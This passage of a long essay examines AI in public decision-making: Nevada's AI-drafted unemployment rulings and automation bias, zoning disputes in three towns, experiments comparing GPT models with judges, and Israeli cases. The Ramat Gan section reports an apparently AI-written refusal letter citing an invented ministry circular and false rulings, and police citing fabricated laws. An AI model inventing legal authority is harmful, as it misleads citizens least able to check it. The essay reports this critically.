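In the summer of 2024, The Nevada Independent put the backlog at more than 10,000 appeals. If a system that was right 90 per cent of the time had drafted rulings for 10,000 appeals, about 1,000 drafts would have been wrong. The number of wrong rulings that reached claimants would then have depended on the referees:

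*wrong rulings = appeals × error rate of the drafts × share of errors that referees miss*

If referees missed a fifth of the errors, 200 wrong rulings would remain, or 500 if they missed half. The formula leaves out correct drafts that a referee changes for the worse. Referees also make mistakes when they write rulings themselves, so a fair test would compare the errors in reviewed drafts with those in rulings written without AI. DETR has not published such a comparison.

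A 90 per cent score can also be less impressive than it sounds, because an appeal has few possible outcomes. If referees upheld the agency's original decision in 70 per cent of appeals (an invented figure), a program that always upheld it would score 70 per cent without reading anything. A draft may also reach the right outcome from mistaken findings, which could matter if the agency relies on them in a later dispute with the same person.

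Many of the other safeguards protect data. The contract bars Google from accessing personally identifiable information and from using confidential data in the transcripts for other purposes. The data must stay in the continental United States, and the state controls the encryption keys. These terms address a real concern about giving hearing transcripts to a technology company, but they don't make rulings more accurate.

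Nevada can use AI in an appeal without the claimant's consent. State senator Dina Neal objected that the state was contracting away citizens' rights "without their consent, without their knowledge." Driscoll added that claimants could not opt out and might never learn that a program had processed their appeal. Telling claimants that software drafted the findings would give them more reason to compare those findings with what people said at the hearing.

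### What a transcript leaves out

Stanfield justified a quick check by saying that the referees had taken part in the hearing, "so they know what they're looking for." This is an advantage over Gothenburg, where the official who formally assigned the school places had never seen them. It is especially useful when the transcript is incomplete or misleading.

Suppose a warehouse dismisses a worker for leaving early. He says his supervisor gave him permission, and the supervisor denies it. The transcript contains both statements but won't show that the supervisor hesitated or kept glancing at someone off camera. Referees may give weight to the supervisor's demeanour when they decide whom to believe.

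Referees may give a witness's demeanor too much weight. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined the results of many experiments and found that people distinguished lies from truth about 54 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50. A system that can't see a witness may therefore lose little useful information about honesty, and it can't mistake visible nervousness for lying.

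Misunderstandings are a more serious problem. A witness might hold up a letter and say "I signed this one", leaving the transcript unclear about which letter. Or the worker might admit to receiving a warning while thinking of a different document. A referee who notices the worker's confusion can ask again, but if nobody does, the answer looks like an admission in the transcript. Transcription software can also drop a "not" and reverse the meaning of a sentence.

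A transcript also leaves out anything that nobody raised at the hearing. The supervisor might have given permission by text message, and a worker without a lawyer might not realise that the message mattered. A capable model could flag that nobody had asked about written evidence, but if it runs only after the hearing, the referee would have to reopen the case to ask. Software that suggested missing questions during the hearing might improve accuracy more than software that drafts the ruling afterwards.

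In its award entry, DETR said the system would free referees to concentrate on tasks such as assessing the credibility of witnesses. That division of work is hard to maintain when credibility decides the case. If the draft recommends denying the warehouse worker's claim because he left without permission, it is already based on the supervisor's version. The referee can reject that version, but has to do so with a finished explanation of why the worker should lose already in hand.

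### When a mistaken finding survives an appeal

A claimant who loses can appeal to the state's Board of Review and then go to court. The board can change the referee's findings based on the existing evidence or take more evidence. Under section 612.530 of the Nevada Revised Statutes, however, the court must accept the board's findings of fact if evidence supports them and there was no fraud, and it may consider only questions of law.

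A common reason for such deference is that the person who held the hearing saw and questioned the witnesses. This reason is weaker if software wrote the findings from a transcript and the referee barely checked them. The statute makes no exception for such findings.

Some mistakes are still fairly easy to correct on appeal. A court can see that a ruling cites the wrong statute, and a claimant can point out that no evidence supports an invented fact. A finding based on only part of the evidence is harder to overturn. In the warehouse case, a colleague may have testified that she heard the supervisor give permission. If the draft left out her testimony and relied on the supervisor's denial, the court could still uphold the finding that the worker left without permission, because the denial is some evidence for it. The court could do so even though the referee might have believed the colleague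 if the draft had mentioned her.

The referee's careful reading therefore matters more than it would if a court could start the case over. The Board of Review offers another chance to catch the omission, but someone still has to notice it, and that may be a claimant who has never read a transcript before.

### Do people catch a machine's mistakes?

Junggab Son, a computer scientist at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, who examined the contract and security documents, considered the Google platform secure but feared that reviewers would trust its decisions too much. The tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking is called automation bias. Daly expected the problem to grow with time: "You get used to it, and then you get comfortable with it."

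Experiments on public-sector decisions have had more mixed results. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023), reports three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants decided on teachers' contracts after receiving a prediction of performance and evidence that gave them reason to doubt it. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. The experiments also tested for selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype about a group.

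| Experiment | Participants | More deference to the algorithm than to the expert? | More deference when advice fitted a stereotype? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 605 | No | Not tested |
| 2 | 904 | No | Yes, whichever the source |
| 3 | 1,345 civil servants | No | No |

The third experiment took place soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud and used an algorithm with discriminatory results. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. This is plausible, but the experiment can't separate the scandal's effect from other differences between the civil servants and the earlier participants.

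These results count against the idea that officials will always trust a computer more than a person. They are less reassuring for Nevada, because a participant who deferred too much to both the algorithm and the expert would show no automation bias by this measure. Nevada's referees would otherwise have written the ruling themselves, so it is more relevant to compare having a draft with having none. In addition, the Dutch participants received predictions, whereas a referee would receive a fluent ruling with reasons and legal citations.

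The legal scholar Ben Green is more sceptical of human review. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies and argued that people generally cannot provide the oversight the policies require. He also argued that including a human can make a faulty tool seem acceptable and shift blame from the agency to the employee who signed off. He would require an agency to justify using an algorithm, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to democratic review before adoption.

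DETR met part of this standard by testing its system at length before launch. But the published requirement concerns the system's accuracy, and Green's proposal would also require evidence about how referees work with it. His criticism of the policies is strongest where an agency has no such evidence, but it doesn't prove that every form of review must fail.

### A tool that made reviewers better

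Human review did work in an experiment on debt collection cases in Los Angeles. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) studied cases in which a company that had bought a consumer's debt asked the court for judgment because the consumer had not responded. Court attorneys had an average of about four minutes to check each case against more than a dozen legal requirements.

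The researchers first audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. In 4 per cent, a major defect, such as a claim brought too late, should have prevented the judgment. In 10 per cent, the court should have reduced the amount, and 32 per cent contained errors that the creditor should have corrected first. Human review alone was therefore a poor standard, at least when reviewers had so little time.

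The team then built an assistant that used language models to check seven requirements, such as whether the company could prove that it owned the debt. For each recommendation, the assistant linked to short quotations or tables and highlighted them in the original court files. In a controlled study, sixty-six law students reviewed cases, some with the assistant's help and some without. The researchers scored the reviews against the majority view of three trained law students who had separately examined each case.

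With the assistant, the reviewers were 6.0 per cent more accurate and 25.9 per cent faster on the average requirement. The gains were largest for requirements that involved a lot of searching, where errors fell by up to 62 per cent and time by up to 34 per cent. This is good evidence that reviewers can do better with a language model, even on a legal task where mistakes have serious consequences, although wrong recommendations may have misled some reviewers who would have been right alone.

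Much of the work was finding a date, address or amount and comparing it with another document. There was no testimony to weigh, because the consumers had not defended themselves. An assistant like this could help with the documentary questions in an unemployment appeal, such as the date of dismissal, but it would be much less able to establish whether the supervisor gave permission. The participants were students with more time and resources than court staff, so the gains might be smaller in a busy office, or larger if hurried staff benefit more from help with searching.

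The form of assistance seems to matter. Worledge and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which 206 law students reviewed legal complaints. Highlighting relevant passages cut the time by 30 per cent without a measured loss of quality, while summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. They also cite research in which general explanations made people more likely to follow wrong advice, while evidence they could check reduced that tendency. If these results apply in Nevada, a draft that links each finding to the testimony would be safer than one that is merely well argued.

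### What a referee would need

Stanfield said that a hearing could last up to five hours. At 150 spoken words a minute, the transcript would be 45,000 words long and take three hours to read at 250 words a minute, so a referee couldn't reread it in five minutes or even 30. Links from the draft to the transcript would shorten the check, but they would lead only to the evidence that the system selected. To notice that the draft left out the colleague in the warehouse case, the referee would need to remember her, have notes about her or search the full recording and documents. The agency should therefore allow more time for cases with conflicting testimony than for those that depend on a date.

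Referees also need practical freedom to reject a draft. Nevada gives them the final decision, but Driscoll worries that referees who often disagree with the drafts will know they are a "bottleneck" in a process designed for speed. DETR could reduce the pressure by not judging referees on how often they accept drafts. It could also put known errors into practice cases and measure how many the referees catch. Referees can't easily estimate the tool's error rate from their own cases, since they don't know which mistakes they missed.

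Reading an AI draft before deciding could also bias a referee in two ways. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, lists studies of anchoring, in which an initial figure or suggestion pulls later judgments towards it, and of confirmation bias, in which people favour evidence for what they already believe. In the British tests of consultation software, reviewers agreed with one tool more when they could see its suggestions. This is consistent with such bias, although the questions also differed.

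A referee could guard against this by writing a short note right after the hearing, before opening the draft, on what happened and which witnesses were believable. In the warehouse case, a note that the colleague supported the worker would make it much easier to notice that the draft leaves her out. Writing the note would take a few of the minutes saved, and nobody has tested this in Nevada. The referee's first view can also be wrong. The same review cites studies of asylum and immigration cases that found extreme differences between judges, even though cases were randomly assigned. When the draft and the note disagree, the referee would have to go back to the evidence and give reasons for preferring one of them.

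## Human boards and judges compared with language models

The argument that language models shouldn't decide local matters because they miss local context implies that the people who decide them now understand it better. These people usually know the streets, and residents tell them more. But courts sometimes find that a board relied on poor evidence about its own town or read the local rules in a way that kept people out, as happened in Concord, Massachusetts, and Hanover, New Jersey.

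### A hill beside the railway in Concord

In 2017 a developer, Symes Development & Permitting, agreed to buy eight acres near the commuter rail station in West Concord. It planned 18 houses on lots that all met the town's zoning requirements. The planning board approved the plan in 2020, on condition that Symes set aside three lots for affordable housing and two for a park for three years without compensation. The state's Land Court annulled those conditions in 2021. Christopher Vaccaro, a property lawyer, describes the case in a column for Banker & Tradesman, a Massachusetts trade paper.

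Symes also needed a permit to remove 60,000 cubic yards of earth, sixty times the amount Concord allows without one. The town's Zoning Board of Appeals held hearings in the spring and summer of 2021 and voted 3–0 to deny the permit. According to Pierce Atwood's *Don Pinto Quoted in Massachusetts Lawyers Weekly* (2025), a page from the developer's law firm, the board denied it because the natural features Symes wanted to remove shielded neighbouring properties from noise.

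People living near the line are well placed to make an argument like that because they know what the trains sound like. The board also had a noise expert, who testified that the work would expose the neighbourhood to excessive train noise. But after a trial in April 2024, Judge Howard Speicher found no credible evidence that Symes had failed the bylaw's test. The expert had ignored the existing traffic noise and the sound that the new houses would block. He had also given a contradictory opinion in an unrelated case before the same judge, in which his firm was working for the developer of a warehouse in Lakeville.

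The bylaw set three specific criteria for removing earth. Symes's lawyer, Donald Pinto, said the court also found it improper for the board to add separate, more subjective criteria about what was good for the town. In January 2025, in *Symes v. Smith*, the court called the refusal arbitrary and capricious and ordered the board to issue the permit. Judge Speicher didn't send the case back for another decision because, Pinto said, that would only have postponed an inevitable result.

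The board did have reason to scrutinize a project that would level a hillside. Both detailed accounts also come from property lawyers, one of whom represented the winner. Still, the expert's mistakes had little to do with Concord. Houses block sound everywhere, and a capable model might well have asked whether he had allowed for that. Judge Speicher knew about the Lakeville opinion because he had heard that case. Software that searched earlier court files could look for such contradictions no matter who the judge was, though the parties would need a chance to respond to what it found.

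### What counts as a family in Hanover

Hanover's board had most of its facts right but misinterpreted a word. The township allows single-family homes in the zone at issue, and it defines a family as any number of people "living privately together as a single housekeeping unit" who share certain rooms and cooking facilities. In 2023 HEF Ventures opened a state-licensed home there for people recovering from alcohol and drug addiction. Some months later, a township official told the company that it needed a variance. HEF asked the board to rule that the residents were a family, which would mean it didn't need one.

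At the hearing on 16 May 2024, the company's director of operations testified that seven residents shared bedrooms, a kitchen and a living room. They had daily chores, sometimes ate together and watched films in the evening. They also had a curfew, drug tests and a live-in operator, and they could not choose who joined them. The average stay so far was 60 to 90 days, with no maximum. Many members of the public objected to the turnover and to having such a home in a family neighbourhood. The board unanimously refused the request the same day and refused a variance a month later. Its written decision described the home as transient and contrasted it with houses whose residents controlled their own affairs.

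In *HEF Ventures, LLC v. Township of Hanover Zoning Board of Adjustment* (April 2026), the New Jersey Appellate Division upheld a lower court's reversal of the board's decision. New Jersey courts defer to a zoning board's findings of fact because it has "peculiar knowledge of local conditions", but they interpret ordinances for themselves. Hanover's definition of a family set no minimum stay and did not ban a supervisor. The judges added that most families have some central control, "often marked by house rules with consequences."

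The board's reading had some support. In 1985 the same court held that a halfway house for ten recovering people in New Brunswick was not a single-family dwelling, partly because they were too transient. But in a 1993 case about another recovery home, it held that a township must write "permanence and stability" into its definition if it wants to require them. Hanover amended its definition in 2019 without adding them.

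The trial court looked at what the other zones allowed and concluded that the board's reading would have kept recovery homes of this type out of the whole township. It also found that the reading violated federal and state discrimination law, which protects people in recovery as disabled. The appellate judges did not decide whether it broke discrimination law, because HEF had already won on the wording. At the second hearing, HEF's planner had testified that there had been no substantiated incidents at the home, although residents again raised fears about safety.

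A language model with the ordinance in its prompt would probably have flagged that the definition sets no minimum stay. Judges have begun to try models on questions of ordinary meaning. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* mentions a federal appellate judge who asked one whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. He found the answer helpful, though the court decided the case on other grounds.

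But a model could also have made the Hanover board's mistake of adding requirements that weren't in the town's ordinance. In a 1990 New Jersey case about ten college students, the ordinance did require a "stable and permanent" household, and the students met that test even though some had leases of only four months. A model answering from memory might apply that requirement in Hanover, much as New York's chatbot gave an answer about housing vouchers that was wrong there but would have been right in many other cities. The board seems to have taken its extra requirements partly from rulings about houses in other towns, so its knowledge of Hanover probably made no difference.

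The case also bears on what a decision-maker may consider. A state official had written a letter distinguishing these homes from rooming houses, but the board apparently never considered it. Duffy (2026) warns in a lawyer's commentary, *Sober Living, Strict Construction*, that the company therefore could not rely on the letter in court. Yet the appellate opinion quotes the letter to support its ruling. The rule that a case must rest on the record is evidently less strict in practice than training manuals for board members suggest, at least for documents about what a regulation means rather than what happened at one house.

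### A blind curve in Framingham

In Framingham, Massachusetts, residents supplied local facts that a court took seriously. The planning board had approved a car wash and coffee shop on Route 9, which carries 50,000 vehicles a day. Three homeowners on Curve Street, which runs beside the site, sued. In *Sara Cline & Others v. Planning Board of Framingham & Others* (Hodgens, 2025), the Massachusetts Appeals Court first had to decide whether they had standing, the right to bring the case.

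The law presumes that close neighbours have standing. The developer can rebut the presumption with evidence that the project won't harm them, and the neighbours must then offer credible evidence that it will. The developer's two engineers predicted 270 vehicles in peak weekday hours, with most of the new traffic on only part of Curve Street. They expected no significant harm from noise, smells or stormwater. The neighbours' engineer answered that the street turns sharply less than 75 feet from the site's driveway, so drivers would have little warning and might swing into oncoming traffic. He also noted the lack of sidewalks.

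The residents' testimony also helped. Paul Rutherford described a "blind curve" and a narrow entrance that made drivers turn quickly or wide. Sara Cline, who had lived on the street since 1984, said the plan would bring four or five people together at the same point. This evidence was enough to give the neighbours standing on traffic safety. They had no evidence for their other complaints, such as noise and stormwater, and those gave them no standing.

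Courts don't accept every worry about sight lines. Rich May's *Appeals Court and SJC Affirm Land Court Ruling*, written by the winning side's lawyers, reports a case in which neighbours argued that drivers of large service vehicles might have their view affected. The court called such concerns speculative and held that they didn't amount to proof. Curve Street's residents, by contrast, could point to an existing bend and a measured distance from it. A chatbot could help a resident without an engineer by suggesting what to measure or photograph, turning a general worry into something a court or board can check. It would be less useful for establishing how people drive round the bend.

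The residents still lost. The board had held two hearings and attached 48 conditions, including a sign prohibiting right turns from the site onto Curve Street. The neighbours objected that drivers regularly make illegal turns. Hodgens declined to judge whether the sign would work, because the board was in the best position to assess the problem.

The deference is slightly odd here, since Cline had watched traffic on that street for decades and board members might never have driven down it. Courts assume that a local board has "an intimate understanding of the immediate circumstances", and that assumption protected the board from residents who knew those circumstances even better. It makes sense for a court to avoid redesigning a junction. But a board that let software weigh the evidence would have a much weaker claim to the same deference, as would a Nevada referee who barely read an AI draft.

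Appeals like these can't show how often boards make mistakes, because most decisions never reach a court and a refused applicant without money may give up. Symes waited about three and a half years for the court to overturn the refusal, and HEF waited nearly two for the final ruling. Many applicants therefore have little practical chance of getting a mistake corrected.

### Who hears that there is a hearing

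As in Revere, the mailed notice of a special permit hearing goes to nearby owners. Hodgens treats this invitation as part of what sets neighbours apart from people with no interest in the case. Mailing notice to neighbours is a sensible way to find someone who knows about a blind curve, but it also selects people who already live nearby and have more to lose from a change than to gain.

Most of the future occupants of Symes's 18 houses would not have been on such a list, because nobody knew who they were. In Hanover, nobody knew who might need a place in a recovery home the following year either. The company had to speak for those people, and neighbours had reason to discount what it said because it had a financial interest. The objectors' interest was less visible, although some of them feared their homes would lose value.

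The court's account of the two Hanover hearings describes public opposition and mentions no member of the public speaking in favour. Two hearings are too few to establish a general pattern, and two of the neighbours at the Revere hearing supported the garage. Still, the Hanover hearings show how a hearing can bring out local facts unevenly. A neighbour can describe the noise or traffic a project would bring, while someone who would benefit may live in another town and never hear of the meeting.

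A language model's summary of the Hanover hearings would reflect this imbalance. The model might help by listing groups that the decision affects but that had not spoken, including people in recovery and their families. Their absence would give the board a reason to treat the number of objectors cautiously, and perhaps to ask the operator for evidence from former residents, though it wouldn't prove that the application deserved to succeed.

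### The same appeal for judges and a model

Court cases show people failing at local decisions, but to compare people with a model properly, both must be given the same case. Posner and Saran (2025) did this in *Judge AI* by giving GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), the material came from a real case at the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, and law students also took part in the original experiment.

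The experiment changed two features of the file. One was whether the defendant came across as sympathetic, and the other was whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent, meaning earlier rulings on the same legal question. Combining them gives four versions:

| | Decision follows precedent | Decision conflicts with precedent |
|---|---|---|
| **Sympathetic defendant** | Version 1 | Version 2 |
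| **Unsympathetic defendant** | Version 3 | Version 4 |

A decision-maker who strictly follows the law should treat versions 1 and 3 alike, and versions 2 and 4 alike. Someone who is influenced by the defendant's character will treat 1 and 3 differently.

Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy did not. The students behaved in much the same way, while the professional judges responded to sympathy but not to precedent. Posner and Saran then tried various prompts to make the model decide more like a judge, but none worked.

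The human sample was small. If each judge decided one version, there were about eight judges per version, so one judge deciding differently would change a group's result by about 12 percentage points. The sympathy result is interesting because it comes from professionals, but the sample is too small to measure precisely how much sympathy sways judges. The result also comes from a single case, involving crimes and laws very different from anything a zoning board handles.

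Models are not always indifferent to the people in a case either. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) tested five models, including 2025 versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They showed a smaller halo effect than people do, meaning that a person's prestige influenced them less. This could be useful in a case like Concord's, where a board relied on an expert whose reasoning had gaps. But the models showed a stronger "virtuous victim" effect than people do, which is the tendency to regard someone as more moral because they have suffered a wrong. Results also differed between models and between runs of the same model. So although sympathy did not sway GPT-4o in one appeal, it may sway another model, or GPT-4o in a hearing where an applicant describes how a neighbour mistreated him.

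### A rule, a standard and a car accident

Posner and Saran's follow-up, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), tested whether the form of the law made a difference. Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?* describes the case of a passenger injured in a traffic accident after accepting a lift from a friend. The question was which state's law applied. The researchers compared OpenAI's GPT-5 with 61 federal judges and varied where the accident happened, how sympathetic the parties were, and whether the judges had to apply a rule or a standard.

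A rule, such as "apply the law of the state where the accident happened," specifies in advance what decides the question. A standard, such as "apply the law of the state most closely connected to the dispute," requires someone to decide which connections matter and how much. In zoning law, a 20-foot setback is a rule, while "no substantial harm to the public good" is a standard. Local context usually matters more under a standard, because weighing it is part of applying the law.

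According to the blog, GPT-5 got every answer right. The judges were inconsistent and sometimes made factual or legal errors, as the University of Chicago Law School also reports. The judges followed the law more often under the rule than under the standard, but the difference was not statistically significant.

These results are evidence against the idea that language models can apply only mechanical rules. They are weaker evidence about standards in local hearings, because the researchers could mark an answer as right only when the standard pointed clearly to one state. When a board weighs a neighbourhood's loss of parking against a family's need for space, there is often no clear answer, and two careful boards could reasonably disagree.

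All the participants in both experiments also received a written file, so nobody had to find out whether a curve was blind, decide whether a neighbour was exaggerating, or notice that an important witness was missing. Advocate Magazine's *Courts will use AI to decide cases. Then what?* counts both identifying the right law and finding the facts as parts of accuracy. The experiments mainly tested whether participants could identify the right law. They are most relevant to disputes like Hanover's, where the parties largely agreed on how the home operated but disagreed over whether it fitted a definition, and least relevant to disputes like Framingham's, where two sets of engineers drew different conclusions about the same street.

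### Consistency and attention to circumstances

Posner and Saran don't think GPT was the better judge, even though it followed the law more faithfully than the human judges did. They argue that "the apparent weakness of human judges is actually a strength", because judges can depart from a rule that would produce a bad outcome. The bankruptcy judge Norton (2025) quotes this passage with some amusement. Posner and Saran also reason that since GPT decided almost exactly as the law students did, it must be a worse judge than the professionals, unless students are better judges too. Eric Posner made the same point in his April 2026 lecture, when he asked whether his audience would want law students to be judges.

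The comparison with students is weaker than it sounds. Their lack of experience in running a trial, assessing witnesses and managing a courtroom is a good reason not to make them judges, but they could still be better at ignoring a defendant's likeable character when the law makes it irrelevant. Experience may teach judges to recognize when a rule produces an injustice, but it may also make them more confident in their own sympathies. The experiment measures whether decisions changed but not whether they improved, so it can't separate these two effects.

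Concord and Hanover are difficult cases for anyone who values departures from rules. Both boards went beyond the written criteria, presumably because they believed they were protecting a neighbourhood from a bad outcome. A decision-maker who kept more closely to those criteria would probably have given Symes its permit and let the recovery home stay. Discretion helps an applicant only when the decision-maker sympathises with them, and a local board may sympathise instead with people it already knows.

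Formalism also has drawbacks when a rule fits poorly. If a town did require a family to stay together for a year, a strict reader would exclude a recovery home however well it worked, and might exclude a household of seasonal workers too. A board member could see that the rule excluded people the town never meant to exclude, but would need a lawful way to act on that, such as a variance. Many local laws provide one, so a board can often consider circumstances without breaking the rule.

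It also matters whether the law makes a circumstance relevant. Sympathy didn't affect GPT-4o's decision in the war crimes appeal, where the legal question didn't depend on it, and arguably it shouldn't have affected a judge's either. This doesn't show that a disabled applicant's health would have no effect on the model's decision in a benefits case, where the law requires the decision-maker to consider it. A much better test of the knowledge claim than the appeal would change both a legally relevant circumstance and an irrelevant one, and check that only the first affected the model's decision.

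Using one model in many towns can prevent mistakes or spread them. Suppose 100 towns have Hanover's definition, and human boards in 30 of them wrongly add a requirement of permanence, so 30 recovery homes lose. If all the towns instead use one model, no homes lose if it reads the definition correctly, but all 100 lose if it makes Hanover's error. The model's error might be easier to correct, since a court ruling against it in one town could lead the others to correct it, whereas correcting 30 separate boards might take 30 lawsuits. But someone would have to discover the error, and the towns would have to be able to change how the model works.

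Posner thinks models are unlikely to replace judges, partly because they can't reliably explain themselves. The plausible arguments they produce may not be what led to the decision. He concedes that judges have a similar problem, because their formal justifications don't always reflect their motives, and models learn from those published justifications. Hanover's written decision was about transience and control, and nobody can tell from it how far the crowd's objections influenced the vote. The court could still overturn it without knowing the members' motives, because it only had to compare the stated reasons with the ordinance. It could do the same with reasons a model had written.

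In close cases, Posner would rather have a person flip the coin, "so we can argue about it." His preference has little to do with accuracy. A better-informed model would have no advantage on a true toss-up, so his remark supports the claim about responsibility but doesn't bear on the claim about knowledge. On the court's view of the evidence, Concord's refusal was not a toss-up, and getting the correct answer mattered more to the applicant than having a person decide.

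## Ramat Gan: a child's school transport refused on invented authority

The New Jersey court could check Hanover's reasons because they rested on a real ordinance. In 2025 Ramat Gan, a city next to Tel Aviv, refused to provide a boy with transport to school. It gave his father detailed reasons, but they quoted an invented ministry directive. On 22 March 2026, in case 63194-08-25, the Supreme Court of Israel ordered the city to pay 30,000 shekels in costs, about $9,600 according to *Israeli Supreme Court Punishes Municipality’s Reckless Use of AI* (Ravia and Hammer, 2026).

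### Two refusals

The boy is in special education. His parents separated in 2016 and share responsibility for him, and he spends eight days of every fortnight with his mother and six with his father. In March 2023 the father moved to a flat six or seven kilometres from the school. He asked the city for transport from there, relying on the Ministry of Education's transport procedure. The city agreed and the rides began. But on 12 September the deputy head of the city's education department told the father that the boy was not entitled to transport, because the separation agreement gave custody to the mother.

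The father tried again in April 2025, this time through a lawyer. The city replied on 25 May that it owed no transport from his home unless it was the boy's registered permanent address. It quoted three sections of a ministry circular dated 1 September 2022, about special-education pupils whose parents live apart, and also cited some court rulings.

The lawyer could not find the circular. He asked the ministry, which said it didn't know of the circular and that section 2.8.3 of its transport procedure governed the matter. The city's quotations were not in that procedure either. The lawyer asked the city to explain and got no reply, so the father petitioned the district court, arguing that artificial intelligence had apparently written the authorities the city cited.

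In July 2025 the parties settled. The city agreed, as a concession and not as a right, to provide transport from the father's home as long as the boy did not need it from his mother's. No court decided whether he had been entitled to it.

### False citations in three documents

The parties still disagreed about who should pay for the lawsuit. The district court awarded the father nothing, and he appealed. In December 2025 Noam Sohlberg, the Supreme Court's deputy president, asked the city to respond, focusing on the allegation about AI. The city's response, which contained another false citation, called the appeal "procedural ingratitude" and said any error was purely technical.

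| City's document | What it cited | What Sohlberg found |
|---|---|---|
| Letter to the father, May 2025 | A ministry circular, with quotations from three sections | No such circular |
| The same letter | A family ruling about "two centres of life" and third parties | The ruling contains neither term |
| The same letter | A family ruling about a child with two official addresses | The ruling doesn't discuss the subject |
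| Response on costs, district court | A 1993 ruling that an authority's legal costs come out of the public's budget | No such ruling |
| Response to the Supreme Court | A 2012 ruling that poor procedural conduct counts against an award of costs | The ruling exists but contains nothing similar, and the city got its date and a party wrong |

Several of these rulings were real, although one news report on the case claimed that none of them existed.

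### What the AI may have done

The city never admitted using AI. Sohlberg inferred it from the invented references and quotations, and thought the documents left no doubt. The inference is strong, but the judgment doesn't identify the tool or the instructions it was given. The city had already refused transport in 2023, on a different ground, so an official might have decided to refuse and then asked a chatbot for law to support the decision, much as staff in Tromsø asked ChatGPT for sources to fit an existing text. Or the chatbot might have proposed the refusal. Nothing in the case shows that AI weighed the family's circumstances, well or badly.

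Sohlberg allowed for this uncertainty by describing the decision as resting on unchecked AI "at least as presented to the appellant." Justice Gila Canfy-Steinitz agreed with him and added that a human decision-maker would indisputably have produced a completely different result. That is hard to accept because the city had refused the same request 20 months earlier. A person would probably have given different reasons, but might well have reached the same answer.

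The invented rule was also plausible. In *הסעות תלמידים בחינוך מיוחד הנמצאים במשמורת משותפת וגרים בשתי רשויות מקומיות* (2018), a letter to the education minister, the chair of the Knesset Education Committee wrote that special-education pupils whose separated parents lived in two municipalities could at the time get transport only from the one where they were registered. The fictitious circular relied on registration in a similar way, so an official who remembered the older practice would have had little reason to doubt it.

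The real procedure was available from the ministry on request, and a tool that retrieved it could have avoided inventing one. Besides the text of the rule, a workable arrangement required someone to establish when the boy would be at each home and whether his mother agreed. The district court mentioned the need for her consent when it refused costs. The parties dealt with these questions only after the father sued.

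### Why the city had to pay after settling

Sohlberg rejected the father's ordinary claim for costs. Appeal courts seldom interfere with a lower court's decision on costs, and courts usually award none when an authority ends a dispute by giving more than it thinks the law requires. The false citations were a separate reason to make the city pay.

Lawyers had already been warned about invented rulings. In February 2025 Canfy-Steinitz dealt with them in a petition arising from a divorce, and within days the Supreme Court of Israel (2025) found more in a petition by a dog rights association. According to Ynet's *Supreme Court fines petitioners for relying on AI-generated fake rulings*, the judges ordered the association to pay the agriculture ministry's costs. The court had been lenient in these cases because the problem was new, but Sohlberg had written that its patience would not last. Ramat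 Gan therefore knew, or should have known, that it had a duty to check its court filings. It carried on even after the father pointed out the errors, and Sohlberg wanted to make sure that no one benefited from such conduct.

Private litigants have to check their citations too. NEWSru.co.il's *Ссылка на ChatGPT не освобождает от ответственности* (2026) reports that a Tel Aviv court rejected a woman's appeal in November and held that blaming ChatGPT was no excuse. The judge said he was seeing more people without lawyers attach a note saying that AI might have made mistakes and ask not to be penalised.

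Israeli law requires public authorities, such as cities, to act with greater procedural fairness than private parties, because the state has far more power and money than any person who deals with it. Ramat Gan had argued the opposite, that making it pay would harm the public, and cited the invented 1993 ruling in support.

### Errors that few people can check

Sohlberg considered the letter to the father worse than the court filings. When an authority cites a false ruling in court, the other side's lawyer will probably look it up, and the judge may catch it if the lawyer doesn't. JNS's *Israel Police caught citing laws fabricated by AI* describes a case in which a lawyer caught a similar error. Investigators quoted two sections of law to justify keeping a suspect's phone. The suspect's lawyer told the judge that the sections didn't exist and that he suspected ChatGPT had invented them, and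 the police representative withdrew them.

A parent who opens a letter at home has neither safeguard. The letter appears reasoned and cites an official circular, and most people can't tell that the circular is false. They will usually accept the decision without knowing that the city has wronged them. Sohlberg added that the chance of discovery depends on a person's awareness, ability and resources, so those with the least are likely to suffer most. The father found out only because he could pay a lawyer persistent enough to write to the ministry. Canfy-Steinitz observed that he might never have discovered the flaw if the city had refused without naming the circular.

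According to the State Comptroller of Israel's *הסעות תלמידים ברשויות המקומיות* (2021), local authorities transported about 337,000 pupils every day in 2020, roughly 58,000 of them outside regular education. Nobody has counted how many letters about this transport contain invented law.

If few people sue, an authority has little reason to check its letters. Suppose a city sends 1,000 letters that cite invented rules, and ten recipients sue and win 30,000 shekels each. The city pays 300,000 shekels, or 300 per letter, which may be less than the cost of the staff time needed to check each one. Sohlberg called this a kind of under-deterrence. In response, he said courts should examine unchecked AI use more strictly and generally grant substantial remedies when they find it.

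That would increase the penalty for getting caught without helping more people notice an error. Telling people that AI had helped with the decision might help them notice, and Sohlberg saw sense in a duty of disclosure where the effect on a citizen could be large. But he noted that Israeli law had no such duty yet, and he did not create one. A simpler rule might also have worked in Ramat Gan. If the city had required staff to attach every circular they cited, whoever wrote the letter would have found nothing to attach.

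### When help becomes abdication

The two judges identified different legal faults. In Sohlberg's view, an authority that follows AI blindly acts arbitrarily because it ignores the facts and reasons before it. Such a decision also barely satisfies the duty to give reasons.

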